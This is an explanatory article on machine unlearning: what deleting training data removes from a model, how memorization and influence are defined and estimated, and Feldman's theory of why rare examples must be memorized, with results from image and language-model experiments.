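# Memorization, generalization and what deleting training data removes from a model

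## What deleting data from a trained model means

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. Demand for it came first from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since 2018, gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, and many machine-learning researchers read that right as covering trained models as well as stored files, though this is still open to debate. AI safety researchers took up the idea later. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) suggested that unlearning could help strip general-purpose models of capabilities useful for making weapons or mounting cyberattacks, but warned that the methods often fail. How much deletion could achieve there depends on what a model loses when some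 of its training documents are removed. A natural answer is that it loses mainly memorized content that few other documents repeat, and keeps whatever it learned from many documents at once.

### From documents to weights

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, called weights or parameters. The function takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Training begins with random weights. The training program feeds in a batch of documents and measures how badly the model predicts each token from the ones before it. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and weights $\theta$, the usual measure, the loss, is

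$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came. Calculus then gives the direction in which to nudge each weight so that the loss on this batch shrinks slightly. The program makes the nudge, $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, with $\eta$ a small step size, and goes on to the next batch.

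Each training step slightly changes a large share of the model's weights, adding to the changes from earlier steps, and no weight is reserved for a single document. A database, by contrast, stores each customer's record at its own address, so a clerk can find and erase one record without touching the others.

Logging the nudges during training and subtracting the unwanted ones at the end also fails. Each later nudge was calculated from weights that the unwanted document had already changed, so the document's effect continues through every later step. The subtraction therefore yields weights that no training run on the other documents would have produced. For this reason, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that deleting information from a model is unlike deleting data from a database. The paper adds that a developer can treat the training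 dataset like a database. A known document is easy to find and remove there, provided that the removal happens before training.

### One target for three kinds of deletion

The training set $D$ consists of the forget set $F$, which somebody wants deleted, and the retained data $R = D \setminus F$. The standard definition of deletion compares models with retrained models, which come from running the same training from scratch on $R$ alone. Under the strict version in *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a procedure achieves exact unlearning if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as retrained models. The definition compares distributions because the starting weights and the order of the documents are random, so even two runs on identical data end at different weights.

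Retraining without the deleted data meets this definition trivially, but it often takes too much computation to be practical for large models. A less demanding exact method splits the training set into $N$ separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their answers. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) explains that to delete a document, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it, which takes roughly $1/N$ of the computation of full retraining. The drawback is that this method gives up training one big network on all the data, which accounts for much of the quality of large models.

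Certified deletion relaxes "the same" to "provably close". Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, consider a training algorithm $A$ and a removal mechanism $M$ that edits the trained model instead of starting again. The mechanism is $\epsilon$-certified if, for every dataset $D$, every example $x$ in it and every set $T$ of possible models,

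$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{P(M(A(D), D, x) \in T)}{P(A(D \setminus x) \in T)} \le e^{\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, any outcome is at most about 11 per cent more likely under editing than under retraining, so an observer inspecting the model can hardly tell which was used. Retraining itself has $\epsilon = 0$.

Weights close to the retrained ones can still reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues show this with a toy regression in which each example controls its own weight. Without the example, that weight would be exactly zero, so even a very small nonzero value shows that the example was once there. Their method makes one calculated correction to the weights and masks the remaining error with random noise added to the loss during the original training. The proof covers linear models with convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl with one lowest point.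 The losses of deep networks are not convex, and according to *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), guarantees of this kind do not carry over to language models trained in full.

Data filtering is the simplest method. A developer who removes $F$ before the first training run gets the retrained model directly.

These methods differ greatly in how much compute they need and how sure anyone can be of the result, but they all aim to match the retrained model, including whatever that model can do. Even a perfect certificate, with $\epsilon = 0$, does not guarantee what the model can or cannot answer. Yoon and colleagues accept that a correctly unlearned model *should* still give the answer if duplicates, paraphrases or independent sources of the same information remain in the retained data.

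A model retrained without the deleted data can still get many of the deleted examples right. In a test on the image collection ImageNet, reported in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026), the original classifier labelled about 84 per cent of the forget set correctly, and one retrained without those images labelled about 33 per cent correctly. Something similar happens on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a model trained without the forget set still gave a considerable share of the "deleted" answers, including some that were hard to guess. According to that paper, this is probably because the retained questions closely resemble the deleted ones, so the result may partly reflect how uniform the benchmark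 is.

Alkhatib and colleagues conclude from such cases that the retrained model is the wrong standard. A model that never trained on a person's data may still reveal private facts about that person. They would rather have a model that did train on the data but comes with a statistical guarantee of not revealing those facts. That is a reasonable choice for someone who cares only about harmful outputs, and filters or refusal training may serve that purpose better than deletion. But these methods suppress outputs and can leave the information in the weights. The retrained model is still the right standard for measuring what a given set of documents contributed to a model. The objection from Alkhatib and colleagues also depends on the retrained model, since only that model shows that the unwanted output had another source.

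### Discrete data and learned patterns

Bogen and colleagues turn this into a general argument about what deletion can target. They distinguish observed information, which the training program presents directly to the model, from latent information, which the model can derive from patterns in what it observed. A sentence giving Susan's phone number is observed information. If one document mentions that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, the fact that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday is latent information, because neither document states it. What the paper calls higher-order concepts, such as an artistic style, the idea of toxicity or the ability to reason mathematically, are further along the same spectrum.

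A forget set is a list of pieces of data, so removal works on observed information and cannot target a latent pattern, which is not the same thing as any list of documents. Anyone who wants a model without "Spiderman" must first decide which files to remove. Removing only the copyrighted images may leave photographs of people in costume, while removing everything related to comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would take out far more than intended. The same problem is harder in safety, because a model could work out dangerous chemistry from an ordinary school curriculum, and hardly anyone would accept a model with no school chemistry in it.

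The paper's example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, such as ones from Disney World, and the model draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse on request.

The argument shows that deletion guarantees nothing about patterns, which is a weaker claim than that patterns survive. Bogen and colleagues grant that removing data may affect latent information indirectly, but they do not estimate how often or how much. Yoon and colleagues supply a case in which deletion can require removing a general skill. Suppose that a developer trains a model, without permission, on a stronger model's worked mathematical solutions, and the model improves at mathematics in general, well beyond the problems in that set. If the retained data do not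 produce the same improvement, the retrained model lacks it, so true deletion must remove it, even though mathematical skill is very far from being a discrete piece of data. A general skill survives deletion when the retained data are enough to produce it.

### The claim in three premises

A little notation makes the dispute easier to state. Let $s(D)$ be the average score, over many training runs, that models trained on $D$ reach on some question or task, and let $s(R)$ be the same average for models trained on the retained data. What deletion removes, for that task, is $s(D) - s(R)$. Say also that a document teaches something if training on it raises the score. The claim that deleting data removes mainly memorized, rarely repeated content, and would therefore leave much dangerous capability in place, then rests on three premises:

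1. Deletion removes only the difference between the original model and the retrained model.
2. For content that other data also teach, that difference is small.
3. Much hazardous capability is content of that kind.

If deleting data means producing the model that retraining without it would give, Premise 1 is true by definition. But we can't tell from the premise how the model's behavior will change. Bogen and colleagues point out that removing a set of facts can change a model's answers on seemingly unrelated matters, so deletion may also cause losses that nobody requested.

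Premise 2 is less safe than it sounds, because retained data can "also teach" the same thing to different degrees. It might hold a thousand copies of a deleted passage, one loose paraphrase, or only scattered pieces from which a capable model could work out the rest. No definition determines how large $s(D) - s(R)$ is in each case. Finding out requires theory about why models memorize and experiments that train models with and without particular documents. When the task is to do well on the deleted document itself, the difference is called memorization and has its own literature.

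The main dispute is over premise 3. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) support it in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, arguing that even after a developer removes specific hazardous knowledge, a model may rebuild the capability by recombining harmless knowledge that it kept. They therefore think unlearning is much better suited to removing identifiable data points, as in privacy law, than to controlling capabilities. The argument is plausible, but it covers all unlearning methods, including those that adjust a finished model and may only hide what it learned. A capability that returns after such an adjustment may never have left the weights, so its return does not show that the retained data could have produced it on their own. Premise 3 needs evidence from models that were never trained on the hazardous material. The premise is also worded as "much" rather than "all", because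 Bogen and colleagues accept that some training data are dangerous in themselves and that a developer may be able to remove them, but doubt that most of the problem comes from such data.

The size of the forget set matters at least as much as its content. If a fact appears in exactly two documents, and either is enough to teach it, deleting just one has no effect, but deleting both removes the fact. Measuring each deletion separately would not reveal this. Likewise, a subject may fill a hundred thousand documents, each of which is dispensable even though the collection is not. Premise 2 is therefore strongest when someone deletes a few examples from a well-covered subject, because the retained data still teach nearly everything that the full data did. When the forget set is the whole subject, the other data that taught the same content are gone too, and anything the model still knows about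 the subject must come from neighbouring fields, passing mentions or inference.

Formal guarantees for small deletions do not cover that case. In the mechanism of Guo and colleagues, the worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of removals. Liu notes that guarantees borrowed from differential privacy, a framework for hiding any single person's contribution to a dataset, weaken at best in proportion to the square root of the number of requests.

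Deleting a whole subject from the training data also requires finding the text that conveys it. Liu gives the example of the association between Joe Biden and the US presidency, which appears in news articles, books, casual messages and blog posts in countless wordings. Even a filter that catches most of these documents may remove very little knowledge. Several groups have trained models on filtered data to test whether real filters catch enough to make a model ignorant of a subject.

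## Memorization as the effect of leaving one example out

The smallest forget set contains one example, and the most direct test of its deletion is whether the model still gets that example right. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) based the standard definition of memorization on this test, as a step towards a theorem about why accurate models have to memorize.

The definition is for classifiers. An example consists of an input $x_i$, such as a photograph, and a label $y_i$, such as "bee". A training algorithm $A$ takes a dataset $S$ and returns a model $h$. Since training is partly random, $h$ varies from run to run. The memorization of example $i$ is

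$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $S^{\setminus i}$ is $S$ without example $i$. This is the difference $s(D) - s(R)$ for a forget set of one example, with that same example as the task.

If 95 per cent of the models trained with a blurred photograph of a bee seen from below label it correctly, but only 20 per cent of those trained without it do, its memorization score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 (the numbers here are invented). For a sharp photograph of a bee on a flower, the figures might be 98 and 96 per cent, which gives 0.02. Feldman suggests calling a label memorized when the score passes some fixed level, such as 0.5. A model trained with both photographs almost always labels both correctly, so testing that model alone won't show which one it memorized.

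A score near zero can also mean that the model never learned the example. If 12 per cent of models get a photograph right after training on it and 10 per cent get it right otherwise, the score is again 0.02, but this time because the models learned almost nothing that deleting the photograph could remove. Rearranging the definition shows that the error rate with the example equals the error rate without it minus its memorization score. So if the other data cannot predict an example's label, as is clearest with a mislabelled photograph, a model that still gives that label must have memorized it.

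Influence is the same subtraction with a different test input. For an input $x$ with correct answer $y$,

$$\text{infl}(A,S,i,(x,y)) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x)=y] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x)=y].$$

Memorization is then an example's influence on the model's output for that same example. For many deletions, its influence on the outputs for other inputs matters more. Someone who deletes a document containing Susan's phone number cares more about whether the model answers a question about the number than about how well it predicts the document's wording. A high score on one kind of influence doesn't guarantee a high score on the other. For example, a model can memorize a mislabelled photograph that doesn't help it with any other input.

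### The average score is the generalization gap

Averaged over the training set, the chance of a correct label from models that saw everything is just the training accuracy. The term being subtracted measures how a model does on an example it never saw. That example came from the same source as the rest, so it works as a test example, and the average of this term is the test accuracy of models with one training example fewer. Over random draws of a dataset with $n$ examples, therefore,

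$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{mem}(A,S,i)\right] = \mathbb{E}[\text{training accuracy}_{\,n}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{test accuracy}_{\,n-1}].$$

One example more or less hardly changes test accuracy in practice, so the right-hand side is the ordinary gap between training and test accuracy. (Feldman states the lemma in error rates, and the printed version has the two terms the wrong way round.)

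Image classifiers are often 95 to 100 per cent accurate on their training data but only 50 to 80 per cent accurate on new data, so their average memorization score is roughly 0.15 to 0.5. If a model is equally accurate on both, the average is about zero, and because scores are rarely negative, very few examples can have high scores.

Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, argue that memorization is different from overfitting. They use "overfitting" to mean that performance on new data gets worse as training goes on, whereas memorizing some examples can improve it. The gap between training and test performance is also an average over examples, so it cannot identify which ones a model memorized.

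### Estimating it without retraining once per example

Taken literally, the definition demands a separate set of training runs for every example. To get each score to within a standard deviation $\sigma$ takes about $1/\sigma^2$ runs per example, so a dataset of 50,000 images needs millions of runs for $\sigma = 0.1$. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, got around this by leaving out many examples at once:

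1. Draw $t$ random subsets of the training set, each with 70 per cent of the examples.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each example $i$, sort the models into those that trained on $i$ and those that did not.
4. Take the share of models trained with $i$ that label it correctly, and subtract the same share among models trained without it. The result is the memorization estimate.
5. For influence, make the same comparison on a test input instead of on $i$.

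Each model counts towards the score of every example in the dataset. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Of the 2,000 ImageNet models, about 1,400 were trained with any given image and 600 without it. Their error bound then puts the typical error in a score at no more than about 0.05.

The estimate measures something slightly different from the definition, because the models trained without $i$ also lack about 30 per cent of the other examples. Suppose the dataset contains two identical photographs, and a model can learn their label from either one but from no other example. Deleting one from the full dataset has no effect, so its true memorization is zero. But about 30 per cent of the models that lack one photograph also lack the other, so the estimate is about 0.3. Larger subsets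 reduce this error but leave fewer models without each example for comparison.

Thousands of training runs still take a lot of computation, so Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained only that layer on the random subsets, which cut training time by a factor of 720. The shortcut failed. It gave only 38 of the 50,000 training images a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for the full method. The frozen layers had already trained on every image, so they retained the memorized labels even when the last layer was retrained without those images. Trying to delete data by retraining only the end of a network would probably have the same problem.

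Other ways to reduce computation work better. *TRAP* (2026) points out that training one model on each half of a randomly split dataset gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate for every example. If the goal is only to rank examples, Zhao and Triantafillou (2024), in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, found that a model's average confidence in the right label over the course of training is a good stand-in for memorization. It correlated with memorization at −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100, and took less than 0.02% of the computation.

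### From labels to documents

A language model has no labels to predict, so Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured accuracy as the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly given the true preceding text. As before, memorization is the average accuracy on the document among models that trained on it, minus the average among models that did not. They trained 400 models on each of three collections (news articles, web pages and Wikipedia), each model on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so each document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from that of the other 300.

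Odd-looking text scored highest: passages in capital letters, tables, lists, and pages that mix languages. An old press notice in capitals scored 0.65 and a soup recipe 0.58. News reports about specific events scored lower, such as a story about a suspended Texas student at 0.28. Template texts, including automated notices about new stock options, scored lowest, at about 0.04. Those notices exist in many near-identical versions, so a model trained without one of them has still been trained on others. Among documents with at least one near-duplicate, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. The hardest documents also scored low, because the models predicted them badly even after training on them.

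Zhang and colleagues used the same models to measure influence. A training article about Israeli archaeologists had a memorization score of 0.378 and, as follows from the definitions, the same influence on an identical copy among the test documents. A report on an ice hockey game had a memorization score of 0.14, and its influence on another site's slightly reworded version was 0.07.

Nearly all documents in this experiment were memorized at least weakly, but few were memorized strongly. In the news collection, 85 per cent of documents never scored above 0.2 during training, but 99.5 per cent reached at least 0.1 at some point. Consistent with this, the models' accuracy at predicting tokens was about 16 or 17 percentage points higher on their training documents than on new ones in each of the three collections, which implies an average score of about 0.16 or 0.17.

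These figures don't transfer directly to current systems. The models had only about 112 million parameters and were trained on their data 60 times over, and the scores kept rising with every extra pass. Developers usually take far fewer passes over a large dataset. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and tracked individual batches of text. The model's accuracy on a batch jumped right after training on it, then much of the gain faded as training continued. Training each model on a quarter of the data probably raised the scores too, since a document's only near-copy would be missing from three-quarters of the models that lack the document. But larger models may memorize more from a single pass, and nobody has trained hundreds of frontier-sized models to measure this.

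### Reciting a text is something else

In discussions of copyright and privacy, "memorization" usually means verbatim memorization, the ability to reproduce a training text word for word. It often accompanies a high counterfactual score, but either can occur without the other.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, show that a model can recite a passage without having memorized it. They collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word from the first half, deleted every exact occurrence from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of the passages. Some had near-copies elsewhere in the data, and others followed an easy pattern such as counting. Deleting the exact copies did not change whether the model could complete these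 passages, so by that measure their memorization is about zero. When a stricter filter also removed partial matches, the share completed fell to about 1 per cent.

The CIFAR-100 classifiers memorized thousands of labels but cannot reproduce a single photograph, because they can output only one of 100 class names. Language models can also memorize a document that they are unlikely to recite. Suppose that training on a document raises the share of its tokens that a model predicts correctly from 40 to 80 per cent. The memorization score is then 0.4, which is very high, but the model's chance of getting 50 tokens in a row right is about one in 70,000 if its mistakes are independent.

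A developer therefore cannot reliably check a deletion by asking the model to recite the deleted text. The model may recite a text that the deletion could not have removed, or fail to recite one that still affects its predictions.

### A learner with one memorized point

Memorization is a matter of degree in real networks, but in one toy learner every memorization score is exactly 0 or 1. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) use this learner in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* to show what information a deletion procedure needs. The data are points on a line with positive or negative labels, and every positive point lies to the right of every negative one. The learner returns the position of the leftmost positive point, and the resulting model labels that position and everything to its right as positive.

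If the negative points are at 10 and 20 and the positive points are at 40, 55 and 90, the model is the threshold 40. Deleting the point at 10, 20, 55 or 90 leaves the threshold at 40, which still labels the deleted point correctly, so each of these points has memorization 0. Deleting the point at 40 moves the threshold to 55. The retrained model then wrongly labels 40 as negative, so this point has memorization 1. The point at 40 also has influence, because deleting it changes the label of a new positive point at 47 from correct to incorrect.

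The deleted point does not determine the new threshold of 55. If the positive points had been at 40, 70 and 90, the original model and the deleted point would both still have been 40, but retraining would have given 70. A procedure that receives only the model and the forget set cannot tell these cases apart, so whatever it returns will be wrong for at least one of them. Several practical unlearning methods work in more or less this way, for instance by increasing the model's loss on the forget set without using the retained data.

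Radić and colleagues also calculate how much information is missing. They use "memorization" for a different quantity, the number of bits a model contains about its training set. With $n$ data points on a line of $N$ positions, and data drawn in the way their proof requires, the threshold contains $\log_2(N/n)$ bits. To support near-exact deletion of up to $m$ points without the retained data, the model would have to contain about $m$ times as much. With 1,024 positions per data point and deletions of up to 20 points, that means about 200 bits instead of 10. The result shows that ordinary training discards information that may be needed for a later deletion, although a learner that stored its whole dataset inside the model could always recover the right answer.

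### Whether the claim is a tautology

For a single example tested on itself, the claim that "deletion removes what the model memorized" is true by definition, so no experiment could contradict it. Memorization is defined as the accuracy the model loses on an example when that example is left out of training. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) note in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* that retrained models still label weakly memorized examples correctly, and that this follows from the definition.

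The wider claim about deletion is that the lost content is mainly content that few other documents repeat. This could be false, since the definition doesn't mention repetition, and a correlation of −0.39 gives it moderate support. The claim also implies that most of what a model can do does not depend on any single example. That would be false if the model worked like a lookup table, where each answer depended on one document. The measurements are evidence against this, though not overwhelming evidence. Most news articles scored below 0.2, but more than a third of the CIFAR-100 images scored above 0.25. How much of a model's knowledge is memorized is an empirical question, and the answer evidently depends on the data and the training.

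Memorization scores are only a starting point for studying hazardous knowledge, because they measure how well a model predicts a document's own text or label. A dangerous question is a new input, so influence is the relevant quantity. The scores of single documents also don't add up to the effect of deleting a group of documents.

### Strongly memorized examples are hard to unlearn

Retraining from scratch removes a strongly memorized example as reliably as any other, but most approximate methods, which adjust the trained model instead, do not. Zhao and colleagues tested a range of these methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three forget sets: the 3,000 images with the lowest memorization scores, the 3,000 with scores closest to 0.5, and the 3,000 with the highest. They graded each method by how closely the resulting model's accuracy on the deleted, retained and test images matched that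 of a retrained model. For the least memorized images, leaving the model unchanged was acceptable. For most methods, the match got worse as memorization rose.

Part of this again follows from the definition, because the original and retrained models already agree on weakly memorized examples but disagree on strongly memorized ones, so more has to change for the latter. But methods that train the model to give random labels to the forget set showed the opposite pattern. They did well on strongly memorized images, most of which the retrained model also gets wrong, and badly on weakly memorized ones, which it gets right. Forcing a model to fail on the whole forget set goes too far when it could learn to classify some of those images from the retained data. On a mixed forget set from CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues left the least memorized third alone, continued training on the retained data for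 the middle third, and relabelled the rest. This scored 0.965, while the single methods they compared scored between 0.73 and 0.85 when applied to the whole set.

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, analyse a small two-layer network whose training images mix a shared signal with random noise. They prove that forgetting gets easier when the network has to memorize more of the noise. Noise differs from image to image, so an update that undoes one image's noise barely disturbs the others. Undoing the shared signal disturbs them all, and the retained images pull the model back. This result conflicts less than it seems to with that of Zhao and colleagues, because they define success differently. Chang and Khanna test whether the model moves away from its original solution, while Zhao and colleagues test whether it ends up near the retrained one. A memorized example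 may be easy to dislodge and still hard to remove accurately, just as it is easy to move the threshold learner off 40 without knowing whether its new threshold should be 55 or 70.

There is less evidence for language models. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) compares two measures of unlearning difficulty on TOFU, a dataset about invented authors. Under the first, a text counts as heavily memorized, and so hard to remove, if small changes to the weights barely affect its probability. The second is based on which internal pathways of the network produce the answer. Their correlation is −0.27, so the two measures do not identify the same texts as hard to unlearn.

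## Why rare examples have to be memorized

The best image classifiers fit nearly all their training labels, including wrong ones. Classical learning theory regards this as fitting noise, which good training should prevent. Feldman's theory is that a large share of the inputs a model receives in use are rare, so a model that doesn't memorize rare training examples does worse on new inputs that resemble them. If so, deleting a memorized example can make the model less accurate on similar new inputs as well as on the example itself.

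### Useful rarities and useless outliers

The theory treats a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations, which are groups of examples similar enough that seeing one helps predict the others. Photographs labelled "bird", for instance, show many species, close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common, and the many rare ones form the long tail. In a training set of $n$ examples, some subpopulations will have only one example, called a singleton.

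Some singletons come from subpopulations with a frequency of around $1/n$, which are likely enough to appear again when people use the model. Others are outliers, so rare that similar examples will probably never appear again. Memorizing an outlier is useless, but the learner can't distinguish outliers from other singletons because each appears only once in the training data.

One of Feldman's stylised datasets, for $n = 1{,}000$ training examples, has 500 items that each make up one in 1,000 of all inputs, and 500,000 items that each make up one in a million. The training set will contain about 500 of the very rare items, nearly all of them once, and about 184 of the more common items exactly once. That makes 684 singletons, of which about a quarter are worth remembering. A learner that memorizes none of them has to guess on the 184 more common items, which account for 18 per cent of future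 inputs. Memorizing the 500 very rare items helps with only 0.05 per cent of future inputs, but it does no harm. The best policy is therefore to memorize all 684, although a learner that knew the true frequencies could skip the very rare items and lose almost nothing.

The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any alternative, the learner should fit it, even though it will then memorize the occasional wrong label. In a well-represented subpopulation, the other examples show what the right label is, so memorizing a wrong one has no benefit.

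### The cost of not fitting a singleton

In the simplest version of the theory, each subpopulation is a single item with one correct label. Item frequencies are drawn independently from a list and rescaled to add up to one. The learner may know the list, but not which item has which frequency. For any learning algorithm $A$, Feldman proves that

$$\text{err}(A) \ge \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ gets wrong}],$$

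where $\text{opt}$ is the lowest error that any algorithm can reach with $n$ examples, and

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen item. The chance that an item of frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once in $n$ draws is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the items that appeared once. If the learner has seen an item once, $\tau_1$ is the probability that the next input is that item. In the dataset above, $\tau_1$ is about $0.27/n$.

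The proof sums the error over items. Each item contributes the probability that the model labels it wrongly, multiplied by the item's expected frequency given the training set. Because the frequencies are independent of the labels, an item's expected frequency depends only on how often it appeared in the training set. A mistake on an item seen once therefore adds $\tau_1$ to the error, a mistake on an item seen twice adds $\tau_2$, and so on. The best algorithm labels every seen item correctly and guesses the most probable label for the rest.

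Feldman's main numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 items and 50,000 training examples, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, five times the frequency of the rarest item. About 17 per cent of the examples, or 8,500, are singletons. They make up $8{,}500 \times 0.47/50{,}000$, or about 8 per cent, of future inputs. If there are ten equally likely labels, a learner that guesses on these items gets nine in ten of them wrong, so its error is about 7 percentage points above the optimum. The optimum is about 15 per cent, because roughly 17 per cent of future inputs are items that never appeared in training, and even the best learner has to guess on those. With only two labels, guesses are right more often, and the learner's error is about 4 points above an optimum of 8.5 per cent.

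With the same frequencies, about 11 per cent of singletons have a true frequency above $1/n$, and these account for about 40 per cent of the accuracy gained by memorizing all the singletons.

The cost also depends on how many examples there are per subpopulation. Feldman works out what happens if something prevents an algorithm from memorizing any label with a score above 0.5, again with ten labels and Zipf frequencies:

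| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Added error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

A limit on memorization therefore hurts accuracy most for groups with few examples or a lot of internal variety.

### What deleting a singleton removes

Real photographs hardly ever recur exactly, so memorizing one is useful only if it changes the model's answers on similar photographs. Feldman calls this link coupling and measures it by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Each singleton the model fails to fit then adds $\lambda\tau_1$ to its error. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example has $\lambda = 1$ if the subpopulations are well separated. Feldman also proves strong coupling for some linear classifiers and expects it, without proof,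 in deep networks. The theorem needs this assumption because a classifier's answers could otherwise be changed on the training photographs alone, without affecting its accuracy on new ones.

Suppose one training photograph shows a rare bird from below, and nothing else in the data helps to label it. A model retrained without that photograph will probably mislabel it, along with other photographs of the bird from below. Overall accuracy would barely change. In the Zipf example with ten labels, deleting one singleton adds on average fewer than one mistake per 100,000 inputs. But nearly all those mistakes are in the singleton's subpopulation, where accuracy falls from about 100 to about 10 per cent.

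In this model, deleting one of an item's ten training examples does no damage, because the other nine are enough to learn the label. Deleting all ten does about 19 times as much damage as deleting a singleton, or about twice as much per deleted example, because an item that appeared ten times is probably fairly common.

Some of a model's accuracy on new inputs comes from memorized examples, and a correct answer about a new photograph may depend on a single training image. Deleting training data can therefore remove some of the model's ability to generalize along with what it memorized.

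### Tests on image and text classifiers

The theory predicts that memorized examples improve a model's accuracy more than ordinary ones do, and that the model's outputs on many test inputs each depend on a single memorized training example. In 2020 Feldman and Zhang tested both predictions on image classifiers, using their estimates of memorization and influence.

About 32 per cent of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is in the predicted direction but not large. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most randomly chosen images are easy and have no marginal value. But the random set contained only about a third as many memorized images, and removing it still lowered accuracy about three-quarters as much.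 The easy images seem to matter as a group, even if removing any one of them would not lower accuracy.

The evidence on single examples is better. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class. In each pair, the training image had to have a memorization score of at least 0.25, and training on it had to raise the model's chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

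| Dataset | Pairs | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

MNIST has few such pairs, as the theory predicts for a dataset with little variety and thousands of examples of each digit. The two images in most pairs look alike. Some pairs are artefacts, because where the influence was above 0.4, the images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. More than 80 per cent of the pairs had an influence below that level, and most of those were similar images from different series.

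Feldman and Zhang then deleted all the influential training images from CIFAR-100 at once and retrained. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72 to 45 per cent. Overall accuracy fell by 2.54 points, and these images accounted for 2.38 of those points. Deleting memorized examples therefore removed some ability to label new images, and nearly all the loss was on images that resembled the deleted ones.

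Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ran similar removal tests on three language tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions and answers by topic. On all three, removing the most memorized examples reduced performance more than removing random ones. For the film reviews, removing the most memorized 30 per cent lowered the score by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30 per cent. The memorized reviews were also unusual. On average, 36 per cent of the phrases in the most memorized negative reviews were positive, compared with 23 per cent in negative reviews generally. In the sentence task, one of the most memorized examples required the model to infer that a man playing a keyboard is playing the piano, and the words "keyboard" and "piano" were paired only twice in the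 training data.

These results are weaker evidence than those on images. Zheng and Jiang estimated memorization with a calculus-based approximation instead of retraining, and such approximations are less accurate in deep networks. They also started with a language model that had already trained on a lot of other text, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples or fewer. Their experiments measure only what the model memorized during fine-tuning.

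A high score in either study does not by itself show whether an example is a valuable rarity or a mistake. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticise research on this theory for mixing up rare classes, unusual but valid examples within a class, and plain noise. Deleting an unusual but valid example makes the model less accurate on that example's subpopulation, while deleting a mislabelled one may do no harm or even help. The survey also describes proposed tests for distinguishing them, such as whether separately trained models agree on the example. If these tests work, a learner can use more information than how often it has seen something, and needs to memorize fewer outliers than Feldman's theorem implies.

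### Combining things seen once

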